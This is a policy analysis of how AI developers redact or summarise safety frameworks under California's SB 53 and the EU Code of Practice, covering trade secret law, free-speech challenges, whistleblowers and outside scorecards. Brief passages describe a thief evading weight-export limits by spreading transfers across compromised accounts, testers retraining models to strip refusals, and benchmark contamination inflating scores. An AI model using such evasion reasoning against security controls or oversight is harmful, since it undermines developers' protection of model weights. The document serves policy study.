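| Full | AI Office | We store Tier 3 weights only in the Alder cluster. An employee who wants to export more than 2 gigabytes of them in a day needs approval from two people, one of them on the security team. We will not release a Tier 3 model until an outside firm has tested these controls. |
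| Redacted | Public, under SB 53 | We store Tier 3 weights only in [redaction 1]. An employee who wants to export more than [redaction 2] of them in a day needs approval from two people, one of them on the security team. We will not release a Tier 3 model until an outside firm has tested these controls. |
| Summarised | Public, under the EU Code | We restrict where we store the weights of our most capable models, control large transfers, and work with outside security experts. |

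The developer would publish two notes with the redacted version. In the first, it could say that it removed the name of a storage system on cybersecurity grounds, because the name would help an attacker find the weights. In the second, it could cite the same grounds for removing the size at which a transfer requires approval, because a thief who knew the limit could stay just below it.

The second redaction is harder to justify than it seems. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief exporting just under 2 gigabytes a day from one account would need about 1,000 days to copy them, so the limit works fairly well even if everybody knows it. But a thief who had taken over 50 employees' accounts could finish in about 20 days, and would benefit from knowing exactly how much each account could export unnoticed. The developer should do this calculation before redacting the number, and keep it in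 case the attorney general asks.

The summary leaves out much more than the two secrets. It omits the rule that two people must approve a large transfer and replaces a condition for release with a vague statement about working with experts. Neither the rule nor the condition was sensitive. The developer could have written that two people must approve any large transfer of its most capable models' weights, and that it will not release such a model until an outside firm has tested its controls. That wording is only slightly longer, and readers could hold the company to it.

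Suppose the developer later raises the limit to 20 gigabytes because its engineers find the old one inconvenient. A thief using one account would then need about 100 days instead of 1,000. The AI Office would see both numbers. In California, the change would probably be material, so the developer would have to publish it with a justification. It could keep the numbers secret but still say that it had raised the limit in redaction 2 so that engineers could move larger files. If it wrote only "updated security controls" in the log, readers might reasonably assume that security had improved.

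## Trade secret claims and ways to challenge them

A developer that redacts part of its framework as a trade secret is making a legal claim that the attorney general could dispute in court. SB 53 does not define "trade secret", so a California judge would probably apply the state's general two-part test of commercial value and secrecy. The federal test is very similar, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains.

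### Which parts of a framework could qualify

A trade secret's value has to come from competitors not knowing it. A company might pay a great deal to hide a memo showing that it overruled its own safety team, but the memo isn't a trade secret because a rival couldn't use it to build a better product. The information also has to be actually secret. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act excluded anything that others could readily ascertain "by proper means", so a pass mark that readers could work out from a system card wouldn't qualify.

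The definition of a trade secret is still broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) notes that it can cover knowledge of what does not work, or the mere fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for cigarette ingredients, fracking chemicals and statistics on the diversity of their staff. But *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that general descriptions are harder to protect than details a rival could copy directly.

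| Part of the framework | Could plausibly qualify | Probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Wording that reveals a capability the company is secretly developing | A pass mark, such as 40% on a biology test |
| Evaluation method | An unpublished technique for drawing out what a model can do | The use of a public test, or the fact that testing happens before release |
| Security control | A monitoring tool that the company designed and rivals would want to copy | Two-person approval, or the name of a storage system |
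| Staffing arrangement | The number of researchers on an unannounced project | Which executive or committee can stop a release |

A pass mark is a policy choice, so a rival that learned it would know when the company has promised to act, but not how to make a model better or cheaper. The company might reply that the mark, combined with a test score, shows how close the company is to its next product. That argument is stronger for the forecasts that the EU Code requires.

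Trade secret claims are most plausible for evaluation methods. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient test that competitors could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The developer could lawfully redact the whole description, and outside experts would have no way to judge whether the test worked. Most methods can't be reconstructed so easily, so a company can usually reveal, for example, that its testers retrain the model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, while keeping the exact procedure secret.

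The details of a security control are mostly valuable to thieves, so a developer that wants to withhold them should cite cybersecurity, rather than trade secrecy, as the ground. Information about who holds decision rights has hardly any commercial value, and Meta has published which two executives can approve a release.

Some secrets in a framework may belong to someone other than the developer. Martinez notes that developers often license other companies' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets". Read literally, that phrase does not cover an outside evaluator's confidential test. The developer could probably still redact the test to comply with another law, because trade secret law restricts revealing a secret in breach of confidence. But a contractual promise to keep ordinary information confidential would not justify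 a redaction, because a contract is not a law.

### What the word "necessary" adds

A developer with a genuine trade secret can still redact too much, because the California Legislature allowed only redactions that are "necessary" to protect the secret.

Judges have read "necessary" in other laws to mean anything from indispensable to merely useful. The instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its aim of transparency, favours a strict reading of the word. The vetoed SB 1047 allowed redactions that were "reasonably necessary", and the absence of "reasonably" from SB 53 also favours a strict reading, although the legislature may not have meant anything by the change.

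The developer's redaction stands unless the attorney general sues. The attorney general would then presumably have to prove the redaction was unjustified, while the developer held most of the evidence about what its competitors knew.

SB 53's fine of up to $1 million applies to each violation, but the Act does not specify whether ten unjustified redactions count as one violation or ten. The penalty clause refers to failing to publish "a compliant document", which suggests one violation per document. If so, a company that has made one unjustified redaction risks little more by making nine more in the same document.

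The Act excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but not improper redactions. A company that honestly misjudged what was secret would still have broken the law, though its honesty should reduce the fine. If a company cited cybersecurity to hide something embarrassing, it could face a second penalty for making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

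The attorney general may also be able to get the text published. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that a legislative committee's analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013, a training data law with no penalties of its own. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to stop an unlawful business practice. SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact, so a judge might use that power to order a developer to restore the missing text. The developer would object that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy. For a company with billions in revenue, a publication order would probably be a more serious threat than the fine.

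### Why nobody seems to have contested a redaction

No regulator or campaign group appears to have publicly contested a redaction in a safety framework. Companies have marked few redactions, so there has been little to contest. However, before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the law.

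California also has no procedure for contesting a redaction short of an investigation or a lawsuit. Under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, by contrast, companies may have to defend their secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. Hattingh, writing while SB 53 was still a bill, proposed two changes that the legislature did not adopt:

- A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or the company's protocols for managing them. It could still redact the information on another ground, such as public safety.
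- The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. The company could offer another way to convey the same information.

Hattingh considers the public-interest exception more important because it would set companies' expectations early, but the review procedure seems more urgent. Without it, each company would decide for itself whether the public needed to know its secrets. Review would also carry less legal risk, since a law that forces a company to publish genuine trade secrets may be unconstitutional.

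### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides. Publishing the data it submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because Congress had promised companies confidentiality during those years. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before 1972, when Congress had made no promise, or after 1978, when the company knew that the agency might publish them. The Court did not block publication and left Monsanto to seek compensation.

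In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court went further. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could publish if that might reduce public health risks. As Hattingh explains, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy even though the state had never promised it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The judges did not all agree on the reasoning, so the case is a weaker precedent than *Monsanto*.

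When an owner challenges a regulation that reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts generally weigh the economic harm to the owner, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner reasonably expected the government not to interfere. Developers would struggle to win such a challenge against SB 53, because it lets them redact their trade secrets. Hattingh adds that the public interest in preventing mass deaths is more immediate than the interest in knowing about training data.

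A public-interest exception would give developers a better case, and that case may get stronger with time because, since January 2026, companies have been inventing evaluation methods under a law that lets them keep trade secrets out of public documents. California would face less legal risk if it applied a new exception only to methods developed after it changed the law, which would put companies in the same position as Monsanto after 1978.

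Letting officials read the full version in confidence is much less likely to be a taking, because the information remains a trade secret as long as the government doesn't disclose it.

### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak, and judges apply one of several tests to laws that do so. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the state needs a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. For most commercial speech, judges use an intermediate test from the case *Central Hudson*, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Under a more lenient test, from *Zauderer*, judges uphold some requirements to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirements are justified and not unduly burdensome.

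xAI's challenge to AB 2013 could influence which test applies to AI disclosure laws. AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the data and whether they include personal information. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a limited summary that it said revealed no secrets.

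On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract. The company had argued that differences between datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

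xAI came closer on free speech. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI products and are therefore probably commercial speech. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that the summaries have little use for consumers, or that California demanded more than it needed. He also rejected, for the time being, the argument that "high-level summary" was too vague, because a list of topics follows it.

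xAI appealed that ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and asked for strict scrutiny. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the lower court has paused the case.

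Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, who said xAI's chances of winning were "probably pretty low". Bernal's "distinct possibility" suggests the chances may be somewhat better, at least on free speech.

### How far the case carries over to safety frameworks

xAI's property argument barely applies to SB 53, because of the exception for trade secrets. But Bernal's insistence on specifics could help an attorney general who challenges a redaction. A developer that defended a gap by explaining how competitive AI testing is in general, without identifying what was new about its own test, would be making much the same mistake as xAI.

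The free-speech argument is a greater threat. As PPC Land explains, Bernal distinguished between making a company speak to the public and making it report to the government. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, laws that compel speech to the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A bank choosing a model could use a framework in the way Bernal described. But SB 53 also covers how a company uses models internally and how it protects the weights of unreleased models, which have less to do with any product on sale.

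A developer could also cite a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The court treated those reports as compelled opinions on controversial subjects, and which AI risks count as catastrophic is also controversial. California could answer that SB 53 requires a company to describe its procedures, not to agree with the state about the danger, and that the state has a far stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in helping people choose a chatbot. This is a good answer for most of the ten matters a framework must cover. Still, SB 53 looks less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a property claim but more vulnerable to the argument that the speech it requires isn't commercial.

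Lawyers told Transformer that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in those two states, but companies would cite them there. The court could decide the case on narrower grounds, such as vagueness, that would leave the other laws largely unaffected.

If California lost the power to require publication, it would still receive confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries, but it would have no right to routine copies of any framework. The legislature could respond by requiring companies to send the full version to a state office, as the EU Code does. Free-speech law might therefore result in officials seeing more of the frameworks than they do now, while the public would have no guaranteed access to them.

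### Asking the EU for its copy

In the EU, an outside reader can request the full version from the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects inspections and public security. These duties fall on officials, so a developer can still publish its own framework. They cover confidential information rather than whole documents, so the AI Office might be able to release the less sensitive parts.

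Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents held by EU institutions, including documents that companies submitted. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend that once. It consults the company unless it is clear whether the document should be released. If only part of a document is confidential, the Commission must release the rest. An applicant can ask it to reconsider a refusal, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

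The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If disclosure would undermine public security, it must refuse regardless of competing interests. A request for the rules of a bioweapons filter would therefore almost certainly fail. A request for the pass mark on a biology test would have a better chance, because the commercial harm is doubtful and the public has a real interest in whether the mark makes sense.

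Applicants rarely prove an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts want specific reasons why the public needs a particular document, and a general appeal to transparency is not enough. EU law presumes an overriding interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, but it has no similar presumption for AI. In 2019 the General Court relied on the emissions rule when it annulled refusals to release unpublished safety studies on the weedkiller glyphosate.

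The Commission might argue that it can presume everything in a framework is confidential. EU courts accept such a presumption for merger and cartel files. However, in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. A framework is more like the clinical report, since it is a routine regulatory submission and several companies publish theirs voluntarily. It becomes more like a cartel file once the AI Office opens a formal investigation.

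No published decision appears to address a request for a framework or Model Report. A request for OpenAI's framework would make a good test, because the company has described its public document as a summary of a separate one. Even a refusal could show whether a company such as Mistral had submitted a framework at all, because the Commission would normally have to identify the documents it was withholding.

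### What employees may disclose

An employee can notice differences between the public and full versions that outsiders can't see. Suppose the public version promises that an outside firm will test the developer's security before each release, but the full version adds "unless the chief executive waives the test". If the public version doesn't mark that omission, the developer has probably failed to publish a compliant framework under California law and may also have made a misleading statement about how it manages risk. Leaving out only the name of a storage system, with a note explaining the gap, would not be misleading.

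The attorney general is not the only person to whom the safety staff protected by SB 53 can take evidence of a violation. They can also go to:

- a federal authority
- a person with authority over them at work
- a colleague who is also covered by these protections and has authority to investigate or correct the problem

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except that anyone accused in a report does not see that report. If the company punishes an employee who then shows that their report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

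*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for its whistleblower protections. A communications employee who edited the public version of a framework might notice that an exception is missing from it but not qualify. However, SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a legal violation to a government agency. New York's general law also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

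The employee can usually show officials the hidden text itself. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, people are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the document. Neither the immunity nor SB 53's protections cover giving the document to a journalist.

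The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can report directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

A misleading public summary may not break the AI Act, which does not require developers to publish a framework. The employee would have a stronger case if the discrepancy showed that the company had given the AI Office incorrect information in answer to a formal request, which the Commission can punish with a fine.

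Neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity covers reports to foreign authorities, so neither would protect an employee in California who alerted the AI Office to a discrepancy between the public and full versions. The office already has the full version and could check the discrepancy quickly, but the employee would be safer taking both versions to California's attorney general, who may never have seen the full one.

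## What the public versions leave out

Few people will see both versions of a framework. Outsiders can still work out roughly what the public version leaves out, because the EU Code and SB 53 list what a company must write down.

### Who receives each item

The table compares the two lists for a company that must follow both. It shows the legal minimum. A company can publish more, and the Code sometimes requires a public summary of what the AI Office receives.

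| Item | Who gets it by default | What the public gets | What only a regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Public, in outline | The company's approach to using them | AI Office, on request: why it chose a particular practice |
| Risk thresholds | Public, in outline | Its approach to setting and testing them | AI Office: measurable tiers, and why they keep risk acceptable |
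| Forecasts of when a model will pass the next tier | Regulator only | Nothing | AI Office: time ranges or probabilities, with assumptions |
| Points that trigger extra tests | Regulator only | Nothing specific | AI Office: the points, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Safeguards | Public, in outline | Its approach to applying them | AI Office: what each tier requires, and each model's safeguards with their limitations |
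| Review before release | Public, in outline | Its approach to checking risks and safeguards first | AI Office: how it decided to release each model |
| Justification for accepting a model's risks | Regulator only | Summaries of the risk assessments and results | AI Office: the detailed argument, and the conditions under which it would fail |
| Samples of evaluation output | Regulator only | Nothing | AI Office: at least five random samples from each relevant test |
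| Outside testers | Public, in outline | Its approach to using them, and how far they took part | AI Office: their reports, where confidentiality allows |
| Security controls | Public, in outline | Its practices for protecting unreleased weights | AI Office: the attackers it plans for, and all the controls on each model |
| Incidents | Public, in outline | Its approach to finding and handling them | AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services: incident reports |
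| Internal responsibilities | Public, in outline | Its governance practices | AI Office: who is responsible for which part of managing risk |
| Risk from internal use | Public, in outline | Its approach to managing the risk | Office of Emergency Services: summaries of its assessments |
| Changes to the framework | Public | Material changes, with a justification | AI Office: every change, with reasons |
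| Plans for a model's next six months | Regulator only | Nothing | AI Office: a high-level description |
| Record of breaches of the framework | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing, unless the AI Office asks |
| Rejected drafts and full internal-use assessments | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing, unless officials ask |

The public learns something about all ten matters in SB 53, but it learns mostly how a company handles them and much less about what the company found.

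If a company's transparency report says that a model poses little risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards stop it from sharing what it knows. The AI Office can, because the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk once testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

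Samples of output are useful for a similar reason. A model could score 30% on a hacking test because it lacked the skill, refused to try, or kept running into a fault in the test software. An official can often tell which by reading a few attempts, and can ask for more if five aren't enough.

The forecasts are probably the easiest omission to fix. A legislature would have good reason to hurry if it knew that developers expected to pass their next biological-weapons tier within nine months, but companies have commercial reasons not to publish their own forecasts. The Code already lets companies base their forecasts on estimates they have produced together. Companies could publish an industry-wide range without revealing any one company's plans.

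Companies report information about internal use to two different offices, and no official routinely receives both sets. California gets summaries of the company's risk assessments, while the AI Office learns from the Model Report how the company uses a model to develop, oversee or test other models.

### How researchers score published material

Three recent studies scored or graded what companies make public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the frameworks, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered disclosure more broadly, from training data to a model's economic effects. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies' safety practices as a whole.

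| Study | Design | Sample | Scores | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | Frameworks of 12 companies | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% | Lower scores on several criteria for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study |
| Wan and colleagues | 100 indicators of transparency | 13 companies | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM), average 40.7 | Average of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 |
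| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators in six domains, graded by seven experts | Nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 | C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) | Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh |

The framework scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and point out that the other industries had decades to develop their practices. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 companies had published on each criterion. That is three times the median.

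The fall in the transparency index from 58 to 40.7 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues changed many of their indicators and added low-scoring companies such as xAI, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Companies' effort also affects the results, since those that wrote their own reports for the index scored higher. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

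But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Scores also fell for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, by amounts ranging from two points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they said more about matters such as their usage policies, which reveal little about how they handle catastrophic risk.

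In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, the expert panel's grades range from B- to F for safety frameworks and from B+ to D- for information sharing, with Anthropic highest in both. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible in the previous edition. Meta has since published a more detailed framework and moved up. But the panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit.

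### What the scores can't show

None of the three studies scored a confidential framework, so they may underrate companies with strict private rules, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute also surveys the companies, which brings it a little closer to internal practice but makes it depend on their answers. The institute's grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

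This problem is worst for security. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and had done least to protect model weights. Good security is difficult to observe from outside, so some of the poor result may reflect secrecy rather than weak protection.

High scores also call for caution, because Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a process regardless of its quality. A company could score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

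The studies are therefore good evidence of how much the public can find out, but weak evidence of how safe the companies are. They can't show whether the EU's AI Office has much better documents. If it does, outsiders have underestimated the companies; otherwise, the Office is working from text about as vague as the public's.

### Whether vague wording hides more than redaction

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten matters. A company can write that it consults outside experts "as appropriate" and reasonably claim to have complied on that point, with nothing to redact. If companies generally write this way, vague wording keeps more information from readers than redaction does.

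The published documents mostly support this argument. Companies have marked very few redactions, yet Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The scored documents date from before SB 53 took effect, but six months after it did, the Future of Life Institute's panel still found gaps in some updated frameworks, including a lack of genuinely independent audits.

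A need for secrecy doesn't explain the vagueness very well. Companies trying mainly to keep details from attackers would probably be vaguest about security, but the best published security provisions would together score 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. These figures combine the best text from different companies, so they show what a company can publish, not what most do. Governance is an even clearer case, because the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, although an attacker would gain nothing from knowing that the post exists.

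Google DeepMind has also removed details when revising its framework. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". The company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Redacting either detail would be hard to defend on any of SB 53's five grounds. Google DeepMind made these changes before the law took effect, so it can't have been avoiding the duty to explain a redaction.

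SB 53 limits how vague a company can be because it requires documented protocols, and a general statement of good intentions is not one. The attorney general could use that requirement against an extremely general document, though no court appears to have ruled on how much detail is enough. The law also discourages companies from removing detail they have already published. If Google DeepMind deleted a numerical example from a threshold, it would arguably have to publish a justification within 30 days.

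Companies are also vague in some places because they don't have an answer. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nobody knows how to guarantee control of a highly capable model, so the full version probably doesn't explain how to do it either. A regulator who read it would at least learn that the company is not hiding a solution.

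The argument holds for marked redactions, but it doesn't show that secrecy in general is a small loss. A company can withhold the forecasts, samples and detailed justifications in the table without redacting anything, because they never appear in a Californian framework.

More disclosure would not fix a framework that has little in it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report published on 18 November recommends that California set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. The recommendation is not yet law. If the state required every threshold to include a measurable test, a company would have to publish the number or openly redact it, so redaction would matter much more than it does now.

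### What outside readers lose

When a public framework leaves something out, the company's score depends on how researchers treat the omission. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues counted explicit commitments in the framework, while AI Lab Watch also included evidence such as model cards and safety research. Both methods are reasonable, but a customer comparing the two companies would get very different advice depending on which scorecard they used.

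Companies also lose something, because they can copy good ideas only from text they can read. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treated as the frontier. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a risk committee with named members. The Korean company Naver tests its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. If only a regulator had seen these provisions, other developers might never have known about them.

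Readers also need the full wording of consecutive versions to notice when a company weakens a commitment. A summary could have described both versions of Google DeepMind's threshold as covering "major acceleration of AI research", and outsiders would not have noticed that the numerical example was gone. Companies that publish the full text do not always explain their changes, though some do. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained its reasons at length, so critics could at least dispute them.

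This kind of monitoring is becoming more important because several companies now judge their risks partly by what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. An outsider can't check that comparison without knowing what safeguards the competitors use. If competitors have weakened their safeguards in a confidential document, the company may be relaxing its own standards for a reason nobody else can verify.

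Checking whether a company kept its promises requires the most detail. xAI's February 2025 draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and that the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. xAI also released the model without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. The draft was not binding, so exceeding its thresholds was not a breach. But outsiders could connect these events only because xAI had published the thresholds. If the draft had gone only to a government office, the public would have seen no obvious connection between the new model and the new framework.

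### The case for relying on regulators

There is a serious argument for accepting these losses, at least for part of a framework, partly because companies can be more candid when they aren't writing for publication. The Code calls for companies to explain the limitations of their safeguards, such as when training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to detect. It also calls for them to report patterns that may be connected to a serious incident, including near misses. If a company published such admissions, journalists, litigants and competitors could use them against it, so its lawyers would prefer blander wording.

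Two provisions of the Code are meant to make it safer for companies to be candid with regulators. Reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office treats a company's plans and forecasts as subject to change. An executive can therefore tell officials that a model might reach the next tier in four months, and need not worry that a delay will look like deception. Publishing the same forecast could affect the company's share price.

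Some details, such as a list of the requests that get past a biological-weapons filter, would also help attackers. Even harmless test questions lose their value once they are online, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and those models would then score well by repeating memorized answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so an outsider would have trouble spotting inflated scores.

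Regulators can also act on what they read. A researcher who thinks a company's justification is weak can publish a critical article, but an AI Office official can demand the missing evidence, get access to the model and, in a serious case, help to have it withdrawn. The official can also compare the full versions from every signatory, which no one compiling an outside scorecard can do.

Finally, publication can distort what companies write. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Publication can also help companies lower their standards together, because a company whose rules depend on its competitors can see when they have relaxed theirs. Companies have less reason to write for appearances when only a regulator will read the text.

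### Capacity, capture and silence

The case for withholding information is convincing for test questions, samples of dangerous output and known weaknesses in safeguards. It is much weaker for thresholds, testing schedules and the names of the people who can stop a release. These details are of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them for almost everything they do with a framework. There is no public evidence yet that confidential frameworks are more candid than published ones. After this summer's incidents, the AI Office reportedly found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

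A regulator also needs time to read what companies submit. To score 12 short public documents for the framework study, four researchers at SaferAI read more than 100 pages, made 780 separate judgements and wrote over 100,000 words of reasoning. The transparency index took its team a year. Model Reports contain far more technical detail, and companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office's small evaluation unit also has to investigate incidents. If nobody reads the reports closely, the office can miss problems that it has the power to act on.

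Outside researchers are also scarce, so they would not solve this shortage alone, but they add readers at no cost to the regulator and look for different things. A former auditor, for example, may notice that nobody is responsible for checking the results. If outsiders review the public parts of a framework, officials can spend more time on the parts only they can see.

The concern about capture is that regulators may come to see things as the companies do. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying a legislature is different from influencing the officials who enforce a law, but the same companies have reason to try both. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer now works for California's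 Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser works for OpenAI. This is not evidence of misconduct, but it means that an official may be reviewing the work of former colleagues or possible future employers.

Outside researchers have similar ties. A lead author on the transparency index joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which SaferAI's researchers later ranked third. Both teams disclosed these connections. Anyone who suspects bias in the framework scores can check the published reasoning against the published text, but nobody outside the AI Office can check an official's assessment of a confidential document in this way.

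Regulators' silence may be the hardest problem to solve. If a regulator receives a framework and says nothing, the public can't tell whether officials were satisfied, are still negotiating or never read it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and other documents to see what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot build public trust on its own.

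Omissions from the public versions matter for future laws as well as for trust. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, but legislators and the researchers who advise them can't use evidence that stays in a regulator's files.

A regulator could disclose a lot without revealing any company's secrets. The AI Office could report how many of the frameworks it holds contain numerical thresholds, how many companies recorded breaches of their own rules, and the range of dates by which they expect to reach the next tier. With so few companies, it would have to group the answers carefully to avoid identifying any of them. Even so, if it reported, for example, that half the frameworks had no numerical threshold for cyberattacks, the public would learn more than it does from most published frameworks.

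## Outside reviewers who read the confidential version

A developer can show the confidential version to an outside expert who has no official powers but can publish an opinion. The reviewer says whether the developer's conclusions are sound and its redactions are fair. Readers get an informed judgement without seeing the sensitive details, whereas a regulator that publishes nothing gives them no such judgement.

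No developer appears to have arranged for outside reviewers to read the confidential version of a redacted safety framework. The best documented reviews of this kind are of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the risks from its current models every three to six months. The reports are closer to the EU's Model Reports than to frameworks, but a reviewer could read a framework on the same terms.

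### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

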